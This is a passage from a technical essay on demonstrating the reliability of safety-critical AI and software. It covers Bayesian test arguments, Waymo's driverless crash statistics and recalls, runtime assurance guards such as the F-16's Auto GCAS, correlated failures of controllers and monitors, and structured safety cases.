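Now suppose engineers have studied the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults. If it does contain faults, its chance of surviving an *n*-hour test is *x*. The chance that the system is faulty, passes the test and then fails within the next *n* hours is 0.05 × *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is one half. A system that has passed therefore has at most about a 1.3% chance of failing in the next *n* hours. Over the next 10*n* hours, the chance is at most about 3.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby use this kind of reasoning, called conservative Bayesian inference, to argue that *n* failure-free hours can justify confidence in another 10*n*.

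Most of that confidence comes from the study of the design. Even without testing, the chance of the system ever failing would be at most 5%, so the argument depends on the engineers' reasons for the 95%. A good record with a development method adds less confidence than one might hope. If all eight earlier products succeeded and engineers know nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the ninth a 90% chance of success. Even that figure assumes the engineers know that the earlier products met the billion-hour target.

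This rarely helps with neural networks. The runway detector that got 100 of 10,000 test images wrong has faults, so nobody can start from 95% confidence that it has none. The collision-avoidance network is an exception, at least for the points in its table, because engineers can check and correct every one of those points.

With a justified prior, a manufacturer can also build up its evidence in service, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing could be enough to start. Each year of safe flying then supports a larger number of hours the next year. Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree. They accept that early passengers run a higher risk than later ones, but consider this ethical because the prior evidence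 keeps even the first year's risk tolerable.

Simulation makes long tests easier to run but doesn't remove the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that with faster computers, the length of a test matters less and the trustworthiness of the test equipment matters more. If there is a 1% chance that a simulator leaves out a dangerous kind of wind, running it for another million hours doesn't reduce that chance.

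Some safety engineers reject any use of failure probabilities for design faults, because they think the numbers make it easy to deceive oneself. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who disagree about which practices make systems safer are already arguing about probabilities. They are right, but a regulator has to be willing to accept "we can't tell" as an answer.

### 271 million miles without a driver

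In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure rule to driving. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would need 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as the average driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

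Waymo's cars have now driven almost that far. Waymo reports that they had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, and it compares their crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
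| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The human figures come from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, excludes freeways, and adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because drivers don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Even without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

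The choice of human baseline affects the results more. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but its reduction relative to human drivers is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles because the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49, respectively. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) includes the company's own caveats that these areas get almost no snow and that the comparison can't account for every difference, such as the time of day.

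An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, supports the general finding. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even trivial contacts, so the researchers counted only crashes they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. Injury crashes were 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

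The overall crash rate also differed by city. It was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, though on a small sample. IIHS could not make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because they don't have to publish their driverless mileage.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object to comparing new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the result mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. The objection has some force if the question is whether Waymo's software drives better than an alert person in a modern car. But for a pedestrian, the traffic that Waymo's cars replace is a reasonable baseline. Koopman complains in the same article that overall totals can serve as publicity that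 plays down unusual failures. For example, the Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses barely affected the average.

The mileage provides much less evidence about deaths. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, against 58 expected from human drivers, a difference far too large to be luck. But the company doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) explains that it has too few miles to do so. Even if nobody had died, the zero-failure rule would only put the death rate below 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the national average for human drivers. That average includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor baseline for city streets. Waymo's cars probably do cause fewer deaths than human drivers, but we can only infer this from how few serious crashes they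 have.

A more ambitious target requires even more evidence. Ten times safer than human drivers would mean about one death per billion miles, and demonstrating that would take 3 billion miles without a death. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would need 15 years to drive that far. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the public may expect driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. They quote a former chief executive of Volkswagen who thought that even a tenth of Germany's road deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused them.

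### Why a new version reopens the question

Many versions of Waymo's software drove the 271 million miles. Suppose the company released a new version every month and counted only that version's miles, about 17 million. If those miles included no deaths, the rule would put the death rate below 18 per 100 million miles, a limit about 16 times the human average. Most updates change little, so discarding all the earlier evidence would be wasteful. But someone has to argue that the earlier results are still valid after each update, and the software release that made Waymo's cars pass school buses shows how such an argument can fail.

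New faults also keep appearing in situations that are too rare to affect the averages. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic with hand signals. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a collision. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that Waymo sent out a correction between mid-September and early November, in a recall that apparently covered its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. A second recall, on the same day as the first, concerned closed freeway lanes.

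Waymo's crash comparison provides no evidence about freeways. After California's ban in November, the company suspended commercial freeway trips in every city where it ran them, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

### A complex controller with a simple guard

Since engineers can't test a complicated controller for long enough, they can try to make its failures harmless. Runtime assurance does this with four parts. A complex controller, such as a neural network, runs the system in normal conditions. A runtime monitor checks what the controller is about to do. A backup, simple enough for engineers to verify, can keep the system safe, and a switching rule determines when the backup takes over.

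*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) calls this the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers until engineers can prove properties of neural networks. Verifiers can already prove some properties, but only within a stated region. The standards body ASTM has published F3269 on limiting the behaviour of complex functions in uncrewed aircraft this way.

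The best fielded example of a simpler safeguard is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which uses no machine learning. It entered service on American F-16 fighters in 2014, after more than three decades of research. Here the complex controller is the pilot, whom nobody can verify either. Pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, or focus on a target and not notice the ground.

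The system continually predicts whether the aircraft could still avoid the ground with one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. A simplified calculation shows when it has to act. Suppose the aircraft is flying at 200 metres per second, 30 degrees nose down:

1. It is losing 100 metres of height every second. If rolling level takes one second, that costs 100 metres.
2. Gravity offsets about 1 g of the pull-up, so the aircraft follows an arc with a radius of about 200² ÷ (4 × 9.8), or 1,020 metres. Levelling out along that arc costs 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres.
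3. The recovery therefore needs about 240 metres. With a margin of 50 metres, the system takes over at 290 metres above the ground, less than three seconds before impact.

The backup would no longer work if it waited longer, and it would interrupt pilots flying low on purpose if it acted much earlier. The designers ranked its requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", and made it act only after a competent pilot would already have pulled up. One pilot told researchers that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

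Hobbs and Li report that by 2023 the system was credited with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. That is strong evidence that a simple guard can protect against a controller nobody can verify. The number of saves doesn't give the guard's failure rate, which also depends on how many crashes it failed to prevent. The task also suits the method unusually well, because the monitor can work from the aircraft's position and motion and a stored terrain map, without having to recognise anything in a picture.

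### When the controller and its guard fail together

A guard can greatly reduce how much engineers have to show about the controller. Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and its safeguard misses 1 failure in 1,000. If the two are independent, the combined rate is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Testing the whole system for that rate would take 30 million failure-free hours, while testing the parts separately would take only 30,000 hours for the controller and 3,000 successful trials for the safeguard.

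Now suppose that 1% of the controller's failures have a cause that also defeats the safeguard, such as a wrong altitude reading that both of them use. The rate becomes

10⁻⁴ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which is about 11 times higher. A better safeguard hardly helps, as the last column shows.

| Share of controller failures that also defeat the safeguard | Failures per hour if it misses 1 in 1,000 of the others | Failures per hour if it misses 1 in 10,000 of the others |
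| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Engineers could measure the shared failures directly by trying the safeguard on 3,000 real failures of the controller. But the controller fails only once in 10,000 hours, so collecting them would take 30 million hours, the same as testing the whole system. Engineers therefore have to use failures that they invent or provoke in a simulator, and these may lack the causes that make the controller and safeguard fail together.

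Butler and Finelli found the same circular problem in systems that run several programs and combine their outputs by voting. If each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million, a 100-year test will probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer might conclude that the programs fail independently and underestimate the risk by a factor of hundreds. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

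Having separate teams write two programs doesn't guarantee that the programs will fail independently, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose each program fails on 1 input in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 in 100 million. But if all the failures occur among the hardest 1% of inputs, each program fails on 1 in 100 of those. Even if the failures are independent within that group, both programs fail on 1 in 10,000 of the hard inputs, or 1 in a million of all inputs, which is 100 times as often. For a camera-based controller and a camera-based monitor, the hard inputs might be images taken in fog. A radar-based monitor would be less likely to fail on the same inputs as the controller, although heavy rain can affect both sensors.

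A safeguard can also do harm by intervening when it shouldn't. If it does this once every 1,000 hours, and 1 in 10,000 of those interventions causes an accident, it adds 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, which is as much risk as remained in the first calculation.

### How far the surroundings can carry the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby would use a similar design for most critical systems that include AI. They assume that the AI will sometimes fail and surround it with guards, an approach they call the dependability perspective. They prefer this to trying to make the AI itself trustworthy through training, testing and internal restrictions.

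They think nobody understands a learned model well enough to rule out faults, so they turn to the methods engineers use for unreliable parts, which detect errors before they do harm and limit the damage if detection fails. The safety case then needs only a weak claim about the AI, such as one failure in 10,000 hours, which testing can support. EASA's limit on learned components would be less of an obstacle if EASA accepted a lower assurance level for a guarded component.

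They acknowledge the main weakness, which is that a guard for a self-driving car has to know where the other vehicles are and usually needs machine learning to find out. They propose building guards in layers, so that a guard that uses some machine learning has a simpler or different guard of its own, and the last one is ordinary verified software. They also suggest dividing the operational design domain into small "micro-ODDs", which might make it easier to establish what the perception system can do in each one. Even so, they conclude that both approaches are necessary, because somebody must still show that the perception is good enough.

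Layers do not help when there is no safe state to retreat to. A train can stop, and a car usually can, though the Waymo cars that stopped in San Francisco's blackout blocked streets and a fire engine. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and neither can air traffic control, because the aircraft keep moving. Controllers get around this partly by giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow. An automated assistant that followed the same rule would create a safe state with each instruction, but that state would last only minutes, until the aircraft reached the next sector or had to begin their descent. After that, a person or a backup program would have to do the controller's whole job, and a program able to do that would no longer be simple.

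Some mistakes are also as hard to recognise as the task is to perform. A monitor can detect that a camera system has missed a pedestrian only if it can find pedestrians itself, and checking a diagnosis takes much of a doctor's skill. Detectors of unfamiliar input can flag some of these cases without having the right answer, but they miss ordinary-looking pictures that the model gets wrong. Checking aircraft separation is easier, because a short program can confirm that an instruction will keep two aircraft 5 miles apart, even if finding a good instruction took a large model. Runtime assurance therefore works best where the safety rule is easy to state and the facts it depends on are easy to measure. Aircraft separation comes closer to meeting both conditions than driving or medicine does.

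Guards around individual components can also miss accidents in which every component worked as designed. Bloomfield and Rushby classify the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as such system failures, or as a mixture of system and component failures. Engineers have to look for these dangers in the hazard analysis, before they decide what to guard.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A developer who uses a guard has several kinds of evidence: test hours for the controller, a proof for the monitor, an analysis of shared causes of failure, and simulator trials with people. A safety case joins them into one argument. It starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence and a stated reason why it is sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby want other people to try to defeat the argument before anyone relies on it.

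Suppose an assistant sends speed instructions to arriving aircraft, and a short program blocks any instruction that would break the separation rules. The top claim is that the assistant causes aircraft to come too close to each other at most once in 10 million hours.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant gives an unsafe instruction at most once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours of realistic trials without one | New traffic patterns or a software update |
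| Given correct data, the program blocks every unsafe instruction | A proof that the code follows the separation rules | A mistake in how engineers wrote down the rules |
| Wrong data defeat both in at most 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's failures | Separate sources for position and altitude, and a study of what they share | A shared cause that nobody thought of |
| The controller can keep the aircraft apart after the program blocks an instruction | Timed simulator trials in heavy traffic | Several blocked instructions at once |

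This layout lets a reviewer see that the third claim is the weakest, because no feasible amount of testing can establish it directly. It also shows how doubts accumulate. If engineers are 95% sure of each of the four claims, in the worst case they can be only about 80% sure that all four are true. A long safety case can therefore justify less confidence than its authors have, even when each step is reasonable.

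The safety case must also be updated when the system changes. Waymo says it uses a safety case to judge whether its automated driver is ready, and crash statistics as a check afterwards. That is the right order, because crash statistics come too late to protect the first passengers. When the imaginary assistant is updated, its 30,000 hours of trials no longer count in full, but the proof about the blocking program still holds. The developer can repeat the trials in less than two weeks by running 100 copies in a simulator. The third claim must also be rechecked, because the new version may fail in different situations from the old one, including some in which the blocking program receives the same wrong data as the assistant.
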